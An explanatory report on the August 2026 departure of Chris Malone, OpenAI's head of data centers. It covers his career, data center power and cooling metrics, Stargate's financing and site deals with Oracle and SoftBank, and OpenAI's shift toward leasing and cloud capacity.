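# The departure of OpenAI's head of data centers, Chris Malone, in August 2026

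## Who left, and what a head of data centers does

Chris Malone, a mechanical engineer, ran the data centers of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, for about 17 months, from March 2025 until August 2026. A data center is a building or campus that houses computers and the power supply, cooling and network links they need. AI companies use data centers to train and run their models. OpenAI confirmed Malone's departure without giving a reason, and by then it had already divided his work among other managers. Hess (2026) reported on 26 August, in *Data center leader leaves OpenAI, latest in wave of high-level departures*, that he had left the week before. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* followed on 1 September.

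Malone joined two months after OpenAI announced Stargate, a program to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure in the United States. He left while the company was still short of compute, the computing capacity used to train and run its models. Whether his departure matters depends a good deal on what his job was and how much of it OpenAI needs to do itself when other companies will construct the buildings.

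### Career before OpenAI

Malone worked for three large companies before OpenAI, mostly on the problem of cooling computers efficiently. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, and removing that heat takes more electricity.

The Org's *Chris Malone*, an online career profile, lists him at Hewlett-Packard (HP), where he worked on cooling for business servers, from 1997 to 2007, and at Google from 2008 to 2020. An October 2008 blog post, *HP’s PUE article, quotes HP Employee Chris Malone* (2008), supports the move, noting that HP's own magazine had quoted him as its thermal technologies architect although he now worked for Google. ifeng's *在职约17个月* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Malone's LinkedIn page, gives the same years for Google and adds Meta from 2020 to 2025, which the Org profile omits. Oladimeji (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head Of Data Centers Chris Malone Departs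 Amid Leadership Changes*, reports almost 12 years at Google and nearly five at Meta, which is consistent with these dates.

The same Org profile lists Malone as still working towards a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That is almost certainly an error, because the HP magazine already gave him the title "Dr.", and an older profile on the site, from his Meta years and also titled *Chris Malone*, shows the degree as complete. According to the older profile, he led the development of several generations of Google's data center designs, which Google then built around the world.

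His name also stands on one of the industry's basic measures. Patterson, Poole and colleagues (2013), in *TUE, a new energy-efficiency metric applied at ORNL's Jaguar*, credit a 2006 paper by "Malone, C." and Christian Belady with introducing power usage effectiveness, or PUE. (This is very probably the same Malone, since Belady worked at HP too.) PUE is the total energy a data center uses in a year divided by the energy its computers use:

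PUE = total energy ÷ energy used by the computers

A PUE of 1.0 would mean that no power went to cooling, lighting or wiring losses. In 2007 the average company data center had a PUE of around 2.5, so each watt used for computing required another 1.5 watts for everything else. Google's data centers together had reached 1.16 by early 2010, according to Miller's (2011) report in *Google* on a talk Malone gave to other operators. Malone said much of the gain needed no secret technology. At five of Google's networking centers, engineers had studied the airflow, rearranged floor tiles, hung vinyl curtains to keep hot air from mixing with cold, turned down excess cooling and let the rooms warm to 27 degrees Celsius. The work cost $20,000 and lowered the PUE from between 2.2 and 2.4 to between 1.5 and 1.6.

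At OpenAI's scale, differences in such ratios can equal the output of a power plant. To run one gigawatt of computers, a data center at the 2007 average would draw 2.5 gigawatts, and one at Google's 2010 level would draw 1.16.

### What a gigawatt measures

Companies in this business size a campus by its electricity rather than by its floor area or its number of chips. A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, enough for hundreds of thousands of homes, as Fortune (2026) puts it. It is a rate, like a speed, so an amount of energy comes from multiplying it by time. A year has 8,760 hours:

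1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 gigawatt-hours = 8.76 terawatt-hours

Stargate's original target was 10 GW, which would come to 87.6 terawatt-hours a year if every site ran flat out. (In practice the figure would be lower, since computers don't draw their full power every hour.) The same target gives a rough price:

$500 billion ÷ 10 GW = $50 billion per GW

This is an average over an announced plan, and prices per gigawatt are hard to compare because companies include different things in them. TechRadar puts OpenAI's planned campus in Georgia at $30 billion. *Clearly, people hate data centers* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives its size as 3.2 GW, which makes about $9.4 billion per GW, less than a fifth of the Stargate figure. Building in Georgia is surely not five times cheaper, so the $30 billion probably covers land, buildings and electrical equipment, while the Stargate sum also covers the chips.

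The gigawatt figures for OpenAI's announced sites can't be added together directly, because some cover all the power a site is supplied and others only the power that reaches the computers. Georgia's 3.2 GW is the total power under contract from the grid, including power for cooling. Osmonbekov's figure for a campus in southern Ohio, about 8 GW of "IT capacity", covers only the computers. PUE converts between the two measures. At an assumed PUE of 1.2, the Ohio computers would need 9.6 GW of supply, and Georgia's 3.2 GW would leave about 2.7 GW for computing.

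Some of the power that reaches servers goes to their own fans and power converters rather than to computing. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, an operator replaces 10,000 servers with more efficient ones. Total power falls from 5.3 to 4.66 megawatts (millions of watts), but the PUE worsens from 1.6 to 1.74 because the servers use less power while the building's own consumption stays the same. A good PUE is therefore evidence of little beyond the building's efficiency.

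### From a plot of land to a running data center

Data Centre Magazine's *Top 100 Leaders 2026* (2026) described Malone's job at OpenAI as leading design, construction and operation. A data center project has more steps than these three, and several overlap.

**Finding a site.** The developer needs a large plot close to high-voltage lines, with fiber-optic links and usually water. The choice of site is linked to the size of the cluster, the group of servers that will work together on one task. Deep News' *OpenAI Appoints New Infrastructure Head Following Strategic Shift in Stargate Initiative*, a March 2026 report that relies on unnamed sources, says that one OpenAI team, which Malone co-led, decided both the site and the cluster size.

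**Securing grid power.** The developer applies to the local utility or grid operator, which checks whether its lines and the available power plants can handle the new load. Often they can't, and somebody must first build a substation, a transmission line or a new plant. Other applicants are waiting for the same engineers and equipment. ERCOT, which manages most of the Texas grid, faced requests for roughly 474 GW of new connections in August 2026, more than five times the state's record demand. Most of those projects will presumably never be built, but ERCOT still has to identify the serious ones. That month Texas governor Greg Abbott also ordered regulators to scrutinize data centers before they connect.

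Buying the electricity is a separate task. OpenAI advertised for a head of power trading in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms its data centre chief left as it pivots to leasing*. In the outlet's view, running data centers for an AI company has become more about power than property.

**Getting permits.** Local authorities decide on land use, and state agencies may have rules on water, air and noise. Their answers can change partway through the process. Osmonbekov counts more than 120 proposals by local officials, in 38 states as of July 2026, to temporarily ban new data centers. Local resistance had already blocked or stalled at least 48 projects worth $156 billion. On 18 August, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, removed AI data centers from a program that speeds up permits.

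**Designing the power and cooling.** Electricity arrives at high voltage. Transformers step it down, batteries stand by to bridge an interruption, and cables carry it to the racks, the tall frames that hold the servers. The servers' heat then has to be removed. Google (2025) describes its own liquid cooling system, in which a pumping unit sends liquid through pipes to the racks, where it flows over the chips through metal plates with fine copper fins. The liquid absorbs the chips' heat and returns to the unit, which transfers the heat to the building's water. The pumping unit has its own backup power because a chip under full load overheats quickly once the flow stops.

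A data center's design depends on its chips. A rack that draws more power needs thicker cables and more coolant, so the designers have to know or guess which chips will be installed when the building is ready. According to Deep News, Malone's team at OpenAI studied how different chips changed what a building needs, while a separate team designed the company's own chips.

During construction, contractors prepare the ground, build the halls and install the electrical and cooling equipment. The job is huge but familiar, and extra crews or money can speed it up, though they rarely speed up a grid study.

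**Installing the computers.** Technicians bring in the racks, connect power, coolant and network cables, and test the cluster until it runs as one machine. Delays from every earlier step add up by this stage. Deep News reports that OpenAI had a team for sites that other companies built for it, and that the team's job was to work with construction firms and network staff to get servers into use as soon as possible.

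**Operation.** The staff then have to keep everything running for years. Google's *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*, a podcast with one of the company's senior engineers, covers power outages, rehearsing for failures and tuning cooling plants.

Of these steps, grid power and permits are the hardest to speed up, because people outside the company decide them and have other applicants or voters to consider. The Next Web reports that queues for a grid connection last years. A late connection is also the most expensive kind of delay, because the company may already have paid for the buildings and equipment. If it has spent the full $50 billion for one gigawatt, chips included, and the power comes a year late, the wait costs $2.5 billion at an assumed interest rate of 5 percent, and the chips are a year older when they are first used.

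So a large part of the job is timing. Chips ordered too early sit in a warehouse, and chips ordered too late leave a finished building empty. The Next Web argues that this makes a head of data centers harder to replace than a head of sales, since the relationships with utilities, planning authorities and builders belong to particular people. The argument has some merit, but it applies most strongly to a company that does all seven steps itself, and OpenAI has other options.

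### Three ways to get capacity

OpenAI can build and own a data center, lease a whole facility, or rent cloud capacity, which means paying to use servers that a company such as Microsoft, Oracle or Amazon installs and runs.

| | Own and build | Lease a whole facility | Rent cloud capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finances the building? | OpenAI, with money it raises | Another company | The cloud company or its landlord |
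| Who owns it? | OpenAI | The company that financed it | The cloud company or its landlord |
| Who designs it? | OpenAI | The owner, with OpenAI having a large say | Mainly the cloud company |
| Who installs the chips? | OpenAI | Usually OpenAI or a supplier it chooses | The cloud company |
| Who bears the cost of delay? | OpenAI | First the owner, if rent starts only at handover | First the cloud company, if payment starts only at delivery |

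The last two rows show the usual pattern, but a contract can change either one, and companies seldom publish such terms. Under all three arrangements, a delay leaves OpenAI without the compute it was counting on, even if another company pays the interest.

Owning data centers gives OpenAI the most control over the design and perhaps the lowest cost over a long life, but it must find tens of billions of dollars before any servers run. Renting from a cloud company needs the least money at the start, but the cloud company takes a profit and makes most of the technical choices. Leasing a whole facility lies in between. OpenAI keeps its influence over what goes inside, while somebody else finances the building and will want assurance that OpenAI will pay the rent.

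The Next Web treats building data centers as construction and leasing them as procurement, in which a company takes capacity that another has already financed, faster and at a price. This distinction fits a finished building with a working grid connection, but it fits the Ohio campus much less well, because nobody had yet built the campus when the parties agreed in August 2026 that OpenAI would lease it. Someone still has to find the power, get the permits and pour the concrete, and OpenAI still has to specify the cooling for the chips it wants. The lease changes who initially carries the risk and may bring in a more experienced partner, but it does not shorten the wait for electricity.

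Renting data centers still leaves engineering work to do. Deep News reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had turned away from its own data centers and towards cloud servers, but the company kept one team for technical design and another for the sites its partners ran. A lease or cloud contract reduces the part of the job that deals with land, builders and utilities, which weakens the case for having one person in charge of the whole sequence.

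## 2025: OpenAI tries to build its own data centers

OpenAI began 2025 hoping to build and own data centers, the most expensive of the three ways to get capacity. By the end of the year, it had arranged for several gigawatts in buildings that other companies would own, but it still had no data center of its own. Malone joined during this attempt, and its failure changed the work available to him.

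### What the partners promised

OpenAI, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, and the software and cloud company Oracle presented Stargate at the White House with President Donald Trump in January 2025. In *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), dated 21 January, OpenAI and SoftBank described it as a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion immediately. The first shareholders would be SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle, and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, would be chairman. Microsoft and the chip companies Nvidia and Arm joined as technology partners.

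SoftBank took "financial responsibility" and OpenAI "operational responsibility", but the announcement did not define either term. The split appears to mean that SoftBank would raise the money and OpenAI would have the data centers built and run them. OpenAI had little experience with that work and needed to hire people who had done it.

The infrastructure company Crusoe had been building a site in Abilene, Texas, since the second quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the program's sites that draws on satellite images. Oracle runs the servers there. Abilene became the program's flagship, but it offers little evidence of whether OpenAI could build a data center itself.

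### The search for sites, and Malone's arrival

Nine days after the announcement, OpenAI asked outside parties to offer it land and power. Its *Request for Proposals (RFP) for Large AI Data Center Projects* required bidders to state how much electricity a site could draw in early 2027 and early 2028, how they would cool the computers, and how they would get the permits. The company was aiming for five to ten campuses of about one gigawatt or more each, NBC Miami reported from a presentation by OpenAI executives. Employees also travelled around the country looking for sites that could support between 800 megawatts and 1.2 gigawatts, and preferred those where a lot of power would become available in 2026 and 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*.

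Keith Heyde, who joined OpenAI from Meta in November 2024, directed this search. At Meta, he had coordinated the supply chain for the company's first cluster of 100,000 AI chips, according to Data Center Dynamics. Heyde told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI wanted to help bring new power to some sites, through gas plants or other means. OpenAI said in September that it, Oracle and SoftBank had reviewed over 300 proposals, while eWeek's *OpenAI Stargate Builds the Power Backbone for AI*, citing CNBC, puts the number at roughly 800, with about 20 finalists. The higher figure may include looser offers from cities and utilities.

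Malone joined in March 2025. Under the request's timetable, final responses were due on 10 March, a shortlist on 21 March and the selection on 11 April. If OpenAI kept to those dates, he arrived as it was deciding which sites it could use. OpenAI preferred bids with a preliminary site design, and it had also invited architecture and engineering firms to qualify for design work. Malone was used to comparing such designs, having spent some 17 years working on data centers at Google and Meta.

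Deep News reports that Malone and Peter Hoeschele, a long-time OpenAI employee, ran separate data center teams under Greg Brockman, the company's president. Each of Brockman's teams had a project rather than a function such as design or construction, and one was responsible for the in-house data centers. Goldman (2025), in *Meet the power broker of the AI age*, calls Hoeschele the head of the Stargate team. By July, Brockman had also hired Spas Lazarov, Apple's former director of data center engineering, and Uday Ruddarraju, who had headed infrastructure engineering at Elon Musk's AI company xAI.

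It's hard to say how much of what followed was Malone's doing. OpenAI's main Stargate announcements of 2025 don't mention him.

### Why OpenAI wanted to own, and what it considered

According to Tom's Hardware's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly delayed by squabbles between partners*, OpenAI wanted to own its data centers to avoid depending on cloud providers, which can be more expensive in the long run.

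Even so, OpenAI had not decided to own everything. The January request asked bidders to propose an owner for each of five parts of a project: the power plant, the substation, the shell (the building without its equipment), the computers and the land. OpenAI could, for example, have owned the computers while someone else owned the land.

Executives also discussed turning Stargate into a separate company that would construct the data centers and lease them back to OpenAI. Some wanted to use it purely as a financial vehicle, to raise capital for chips and infrastructure. The first version was close to what the partners had announced in January, and it would have worked roughly like this:

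1. The new company raises some money from shareholders and borrows the rest.
2. It builds a data center and leases it to OpenAI.
3. OpenAI pays rent, and the company uses the rent to repay its lenders.

Outside shareholders could have shared the cost, and OpenAI would not have had to borrow in its own name. But such a company would have relied on rent to repay its loans. With OpenAI as the only tenant, lending to the company would have been almost as risky as lending to OpenAI itself, unless SoftBank or another financially strong company had promised to cover the payments.

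None of these ideas came to pass. The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* reports that the partners argued over how to structure the venture and who was responsible for what. More than a year after the announcement, the venture had no staff and was not actively developing any data centers.

### What lenders wanted

According to unnamed sources, OpenAI found that it would have to pay a significant premium to borrow on its own, and lenders offered materially better terms if a more creditworthy tenant such as Oracle signed the lease. A data center loan runs for years, and the lender gets its money back only if the tenant keeps paying. Lenders therefore ordinarily charge a higher interest rate when the tenant is losing money, to cover the risk that payments stop.

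A small difference in the rate is expensive at this scale. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a developer borrows $10 billion and pays 6 percent with Oracle as the tenant, or 8 percent with OpenAI:

$10 billion × 6% = $600 million a year

$10 billion × 8% = $800 million a year

The two extra percentage points cost $200 million a year, or $2 billion over ten years if the full amount stayed outstanding, which is a fifth of the original loan. On the whole $500 billion of Stargate, the same two points would cost $10 billion a year, though that is an upper limit because shareholders would have put up part of the money. OpenAI's revenue was reportedly about $13 billion a year in November 2025, according to Goldman.

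The rates that lenders quoted to OpenAI are not public, but three loans to other companies give an idea of the gap. In July 2025 CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI chips, borrowed $2.6 billion to serve a long-term contract with OpenAI, at four percentage points over SOFR, a benchmark interest rate for dollar loans (CoreWeave, 2025). In October 2025 banks were preparing loans of $38 billion for two sites that the developer Vantage was building for Oracle, which would use them to supply OpenAI. Amodeo's *Record US$38b debt sale nears for Oracle-tied data centres* gives the expected rate as around 2.5 points over the benchmark. In March 2026 CoreWeave raised $8.5 billion with a loan backed by contracts with Meta, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). Converge Digest gives the rate on the floating-rate part as 2.25 points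 over SOFR.

| Borrower and date | Customer whose payments support the loan | Points over the benchmark | Cost of those points per $10 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, July 2025 | OpenAI | 4 | $400 million |
| Vantage, October 2025 (expected) | Oracle, supplying OpenAI | about 2.5 | about $250 million |
| CoreWeave, March 2026 | Meta | 2.25 | $225 million |

Financing capacity for OpenAI cost about 1.5 percentage points less with Oracle as an intermediary, which comes to about $570 million a year in interest on the $38 billion for Vantage. The comparison is rough because chips lose value faster than buildings, so loans against them tend to cost more whoever the customer is. CoreWeave's own credit may also have improved by 2026. Still, the difference is consistent with what OpenAI's lenders reportedly described.

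Oracle has to earn a profit on the capacity, and it carries the risk that OpenAI stops paying. If it charges OpenAI more than $200 million a year for each $10 billion to cover that profit and risk, then in the illustration above OpenAI would have done better to pay the lenders' premium and own the building, assuming the loan was available.

Published accounts disagree on this point, though all of them draw on reporting by The Information, where Anissa Gardizy wrote *Inside OpenAI's Scramble to Get Computing Power After Stargate Stalled*. Gardizy later moved to The Wall Street Journal and broke the news of Malone's exit. One Tom's Hardware article describes a premium on borrowing, which implies that OpenAI could have obtained loans at a higher cost. The Decoder reports that lenders were unwilling to back projects worth billions for a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model.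 The other Tom's Hardware article reports that OpenAI's investors balked at the upfront cost. A high enough premium is hard to distinguish from a refusal, and all three accounts could be true of different lenders or different months.

OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank declined to comment on the report. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, came closest to confirming it when she said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the company deliberately worked with partners to protect its balance sheet. OpenAI may have done so because it could not borrow cheaply, or because it preferred not to borrow.

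By autumn, OpenAI had not entirely given up on owning data centers. Goldman notes that Nvidia had reportedly discussed guaranteeing loans that OpenAI would use to build them. Nvidia would have repaid the lenders if OpenAI could not, so the lenders could have based the interest rates largely on Nvidia's credit.

### Oracle signs for 4.5 gigawatts

After failing to get financing, OpenAI went back to its Stargate partners but dealt with them one at a time. It paused its plan for a 1 GW site in Texas while it negotiated with Oracle. On 22 July 2025, the two companies announced an agreement to develop 4.5 GW of additional capacity in the United States.

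The Oracle agreement came at a convenient time for OpenAI, because The Wall Street Journal had reported that same week that Stargate had not completed a single deal and was likely to produce only one small data center that year, probably in Ohio, according to Axios' *OpenAI's data center ambitions collide with reality* (2025). The agreement added 4.5 GW to the 800 MW already under development in Abilene, for a total of 5.3 GW. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) puts the total at over 5 GW and more than 2 million chips, or roughly 2.5 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the data center's other power use.

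In the same announcement, OpenAI redefined Stargate from the "new company" of January to an "AI infrastructure platform" that covered its partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave. Capacity that Oracle financed and ran now counted towards the 10 GW target, so OpenAI could report progress on Stargate without building anything itself.

OpenAI later valued the agreement at more than $300 billion over five years. That is an average of at least $60 billion a year, more than four times OpenAI's reported revenue at the time. If a project runs late or over budget, both companies pay towards the extra cost, and if it comes in under budget, both benefit. Neither The Decoder nor Tom's Hardware gives each company's share.

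A customer who rents cloud capacity normally leaves the risk of overruns to the provider. Here OpenAI took on part of that risk, although it would not own the buildings. It also gained a direct interest in how well other companies designed and built their sites, so a team like Malone's had work to do even where OpenAI was only a customer.

The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world’s biggest bond fund* reports that Oracle's credit rating is BBB, towards the lower end of investment grade, with a negative outlook. When a developer needed $16.3 billion for a campus in Michigan, US banks pulled back and the bond investor PIMCO took roughly $10 billion of the debt. Oracle's commitment made borrowing cheaper, but its ability to pay depends heavily on OpenAI.

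### Six sites and nearly 7 gigawatts

On 23 September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named five new sites. Together with Abilene and some CoreWeave projects, these brought Stargate to nearly 7 GW of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years, according to OpenAI (2025). The builders in this table come mostly from Epoch AI's survey.

| Site | OpenAI's main partner | Builder |
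|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | Crusoe |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Oracle | Vantage |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Oracle | STACK Infrastructure |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Oracle | Vantage |
| Milam County, Texas | SoftBank | SB Energy |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | SoftBank |

OpenAI is not the builder at any of them.

OpenAI put the combined capacity of the three new Oracle sites and a possible 600-megawatt expansion near Abilene at over 5.5 GW. It said the two SoftBank sites could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months. Those figures add up to 7 GW without Abilene itself or CoreWeave, so the "nearly 7" figure must come from a different way of counting. All of this capacity was planned, and Oracle (2025), in a fact sheet for the same announcement, also called the Abilene expansion only "potential".

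OpenAI said it was on a clear path to securing the full 10 GW by the end of 2025. It missed that goal with Oracle and SoftBank, according to The Decoder, and turned to other suppliers, including Amazon and Google.

### The dispute over Milam County

OpenAI had hoped to build its first data center itself at a site in Milam County, Texas. This was probably the Texas project that OpenAI had put on hold during the talks with Oracle. When OpenAI returned to the project, SoftBank joined as a partner and wanted to develop and own the site outright.

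The September announcement obscured this disagreement. It described Milam County as a joint development with SB Energy, a SoftBank company that would provide "powered infrastructure", but did not specify who would own the data center. In September and October, OpenAI's team travelled to Japan several times to negotiate with Son, reportedly for hours at a time.

They published their settlement on 9 January 2026. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy, which builds and operates the campus, and OpenAI signed a lease for 1.2 GW (OpenAI, 2026). The three companies also agreed to a "non-exclusive" partnership to develop a new model for data centers that combines OpenAI's "first-party data center design" with SB Energy's construction and energy work.

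Tom's Hardware later described OpenAI as operating the site as well as designing it, but OpenAI's own announcement, which is the better source, contradicts this.

OpenAI's $500 million investment was small compared with the likely cost of the campus. At the roughly $9.4 billion per gigawatt of OpenAI's later Georgia project, which probably excludes the chips, 1.2 GW would cost about $11 billion. The investment was less than 5 percent of that, and it went into SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy as a whole, which was developing several other campuses. OpenAI got a long lease and a stake in its landlord, while SB Energy owned the project and had to finance it.

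### What control of the design covers

OpenAI also got control of the design. According to The Information's reporting, as Tom's Hardware summarizes it, this covers four areas:

- **Cluster architecture:** how the chips are grouped and connected, and how many of them work as one unit to train a model or to run it for users.
- **Cooling systems:** how the building carries heat away from the chips.
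- **Rack configurations:** what goes into each rack and how densely.
- **Power infrastructure:** how electricity gets from the site's supply to the racks.

These choices depend on one another, because packing more chips into a rack shortens the connections between them but requires more cooling and power. A landlord who chose the cooling and power alone would in effect decide which chips the tenant could install. OpenAI was arranging to buy chips from Nvidia and AMD and to develop its own with Broadcom, so it had good reason to make these decisions together.

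The reported terms concern Milam County, so they don't support the broader claim by Tom's Hardware that OpenAI has design authority over every campus it occupies. Oracle owns the hardware at most of the other sites, according to Epoch AI. In Milam County, OpenAI decides how to arrange the hardware, but Epoch AI concludes from the 2025 announcements that SoftBank will own it.

The settlement also gave SB Energy most of the work outside the computer halls. It plans to build new power generation for the campus, and it has to get the buildings finished on time. Any cooling system OpenAI specifies can't be installed until those buildings are ready.

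Malone's job at OpenAI covered the design, construction and operation of data centers. In Milam County, where OpenAI had come closest to building its own data center, the company kept responsibility for design and gave construction and operation to SB Energy.

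## November 2025 to July 2026: rented capacity and a divided team

In November 2025, two months before it settled with SoftBank over Milam County, OpenAI hired Sachin Katti, who would take charge of Malone's work. Katti came from the chip company Intel, where he had been chief technology and AI officer for less than a year, according to Bloomberg's *Intel AI Chief Leaves for OpenAI After Less Than a Year* (2025). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote on social media that Katti would work "on designing and building our compute infrastructure". Katti had spent much of his career in academia, and Bloomberg's *The Former Academic Guiding OpenAI’s Trillion-Dollar AI Buildout* (2026) reports that he likes to say he had no real job until he joined Intel.

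Katti's role was broader than Malone's. According to Tom's Hardware, Katti oversaw the choice of chips and the plan for all of OpenAI's compute. He also had to develop data center designs that OpenAI would own as intellectual property. The company could then negotiate with each new partner from its own designs, instead of fitting its servers into the partner's plans. The Milam County agreement of January 2026 followed this pattern. Katti and Malone now shared responsibility for design, the part of the data center work that OpenAI was most certain to keep.

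### From building to renting

On 18 January 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), publicly set out the company's policy in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. She wrote that demand for compute was uneven and that the company managed this by keeping its balance sheet light, "partnering rather than owning" and signing flexible contracts.

Friar had figures to support this:

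| Year | Compute | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | more than $20 billion |

OpenAI's compute more than tripled in the year it tried and failed to build its own data centers, and all of the increase came from other companies' facilities.

Revenue stayed at roughly $10 billion a year per gigawatt. Friar concludes that more compute would have brought in customers and money faster, which is plausible, but the figures would look the same if demand had come first and OpenAI had rented servers to meet it. The figures also make the lenders' caution easier to understand, because at Stargate's average price of $50 billion, a gigawatt costs as much as five years of revenue before wages or any other expense is deducted.

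The wider press noticed the change of policy in March 2026. On March 16, Gardizy (2026), in *OpenAI Names New Infrastructure Leaders Following Stargate Strategy Shift*, reported that OpenAI had decided to rent more servers from the large cloud companies rather than build its own data centers. Accounts differ on how final this was. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters* describes the plans as scrapped, while Deep News reports that OpenAI gave them a lower priority. The milder version seems safer, because OpenAI never announced that it had given up owning data centers.

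Katti gave the length of construction as one reason for renting. Data centers take about as long to build as they always have, he told Bloomberg, according to The Deep Dive: "It's a three-year cycle. But our needs are changing every three months." Nvidia planned new generations of chips for 2026, 2027 and 2028, so a building that OpenAI designed in early 2026 could open with the wrong cooling for the chips then on sale.

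This is a good argument for renting servers in a building that already has power. It is weaker where the cloud company must build first, as Oracle had to at most of the Stargate sites, because the three years pass anyway. OpenAI also had to commit long in advance, including more than $300 billion to Oracle over five years. Renting does let OpenAI spread its orders over several suppliers, so a wrong guess at one site does less damage. But The Deep Dive points out that some of those suppliers, such as Amazon and Google, compete with OpenAI for AI customers.

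### How much OpenAI cut its spending plan

OpenAI also lowered the spending figure it gave investors. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, a figure Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited in a letter asking him whether OpenAI would seek government support. By February 2026 the company was telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, according to one unnamed person cited in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026). The reduction was probably smaller than the two totals suggest, because the second covers a shorter period.

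The first figure runs to 2033 and the second only to 2030. If the spending were even, and the second period began in 2026, they would compare like this:

$1.4 trillion ÷ 8 years = $175 billion a year

$600 billion ÷ 5 years = $120 billion a year

That is a cut of 31 percent, rather than the 57 percent found by comparing only the totals. Even 31 percent may be too high, because spending was likely to grow as sites opened. OpenAI could in principle spend $600 billion by 2030 and the remaining $800 billion over the next three years, or about $267 billion a year. That is nearly as much as all the revenue it forecast for 2030.

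The contracts support the same conclusion. Warren's letter lists $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and $300 billion from Oracle. If OpenAI had to pay both in full by 2030, only $50 billion of the $600 billion would be left for all other suppliers. Presumably some of the payments fall later, or OpenAI expected to renegotiate. Deep News also reports that OpenAI expected to spend up to $665 billion by 2030 on cloud servers alone. OpenAI had clearly become more careful about the number it presented to investors, but it is much less clear that it had canceled $800 billion of spending. By the summer its forecasts were rising again.

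### The dropped expansion at Abilene

One definite cut was the proposed expansion of OpenAI's flagship campus in Abilene, Texas. The campus was to have eight buildings and about 1.2 GW of capacity, and OpenAI and Oracle had discussed adding another 600 MW. On 6 March 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* reported that the companies had dropped the expansion after talks dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs.

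Katti replied on social media the same day, according to Argus Media's *Stargate stall shows ERCOT's planning problem* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI had considered expanding the site but "chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". He added that it had more than half a dozen other sites under development, including one with Oracle in Wisconsin. Oracle called the press coverage "false and incorrect" but did not say whether it had dropped the expansion lease.

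Katti's account and Bloomberg's are compatible, since one concerns where the capacity went and the other why the talks failed. The wait for more electricity may connect them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas*, Oracle wanted OpenAI to take six more buildings, but the extra power would not arrive for at least a year. By then Nvidia would be selling its next chips, Vera Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* says producing text with them costs about a tenth as much as with the Blackwell chips already in Abilene, and argues that OpenAI would have been paying for outdated hardware.

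The argument about chips is incomplete, because OpenAI could presumably have asked for Rubin chips in the new buildings too. The late power is a stronger reason, since it made sense to send the new chips to another site if it could supply electricity sooner. Tom's Hardware also mentions a winter storm that disrupted liquid cooling at the campus for several days, but that can hardly have been decisive, since OpenAI kept the other 1.2 GW.

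To keep its competitor AMD's chips off the campus, Nvidia reportedly paid the developer, Crusoe, a $150 million deposit to hold the space, then approached Meta as a possible tenant. Microsoft took over the project on 27 March, with two buildings and a new 900-megawatt power plant on the site (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want*). Because Microsoft could pay for its own power plant, the wait for electricity was evidently less of a problem for it. Money therefore probably played some part in OpenAI's decision, even if the timing of the power was the immediate problem.

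Katti described the change as a reallocation, and OpenAI's total commitments did grow. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), dated 29 April, put the capacity the company had secured in the United States at more than 10 GW, with over 3 GW added in the previous 90 days, a period that includes March. The added capacity is at least five times the 600 megawatts OpenAI gave up in Abilene. But Katti never identified the sites that received those 600 megawatts, and "secured" capacity is mostly contracted. OpenAI had only about 1.9 GW in use in 2025.

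In the same post, OpenAI said it was ahead of schedule and its strategy had not changed. It was ahead of the original 2029 deadline for 10 GW, but in September 2025 it had expected to meet that target by the end of 2025. It also said that "financing models and partnership structures may evolve". A company that mainly wants compute can reasonably treat those as details, but they determined the work of the people OpenAI had hired to build data centers.

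### Three groups under Katti

The reorganization that Gardizy reported in March divided the compute staff by function rather than by project. Katti now oversaw three groups and reported to Brockman himself. Deep News gives the leaders:

| Group | Leader from March 2026 | Earlier arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Technical design | Chris Malone and Adrian Caulfield, a former Microsoft engineering head | Malone ran a data center team under Brockman |
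| Commercial partnerships | Peter Hoeschele | Hoeschele ran a separate data center team under Brockman |
| Management of sites | Nick Saddock, a former data center director at Google's parent company, Alphabet | Keith Heyde directed the construction of Stargate sites |

Hoeschele's group managed the contracts with Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. It also handled an agreement to use up to 6 GW of AMD's chips, which gave OpenAI a right to as much as 10 percent of AMD's shares. Richard Ho, who led the design of OpenAI's own chips, stayed outside the three groups and continued to report directly to Brockman, while Malone and Hoeschele no longer did.

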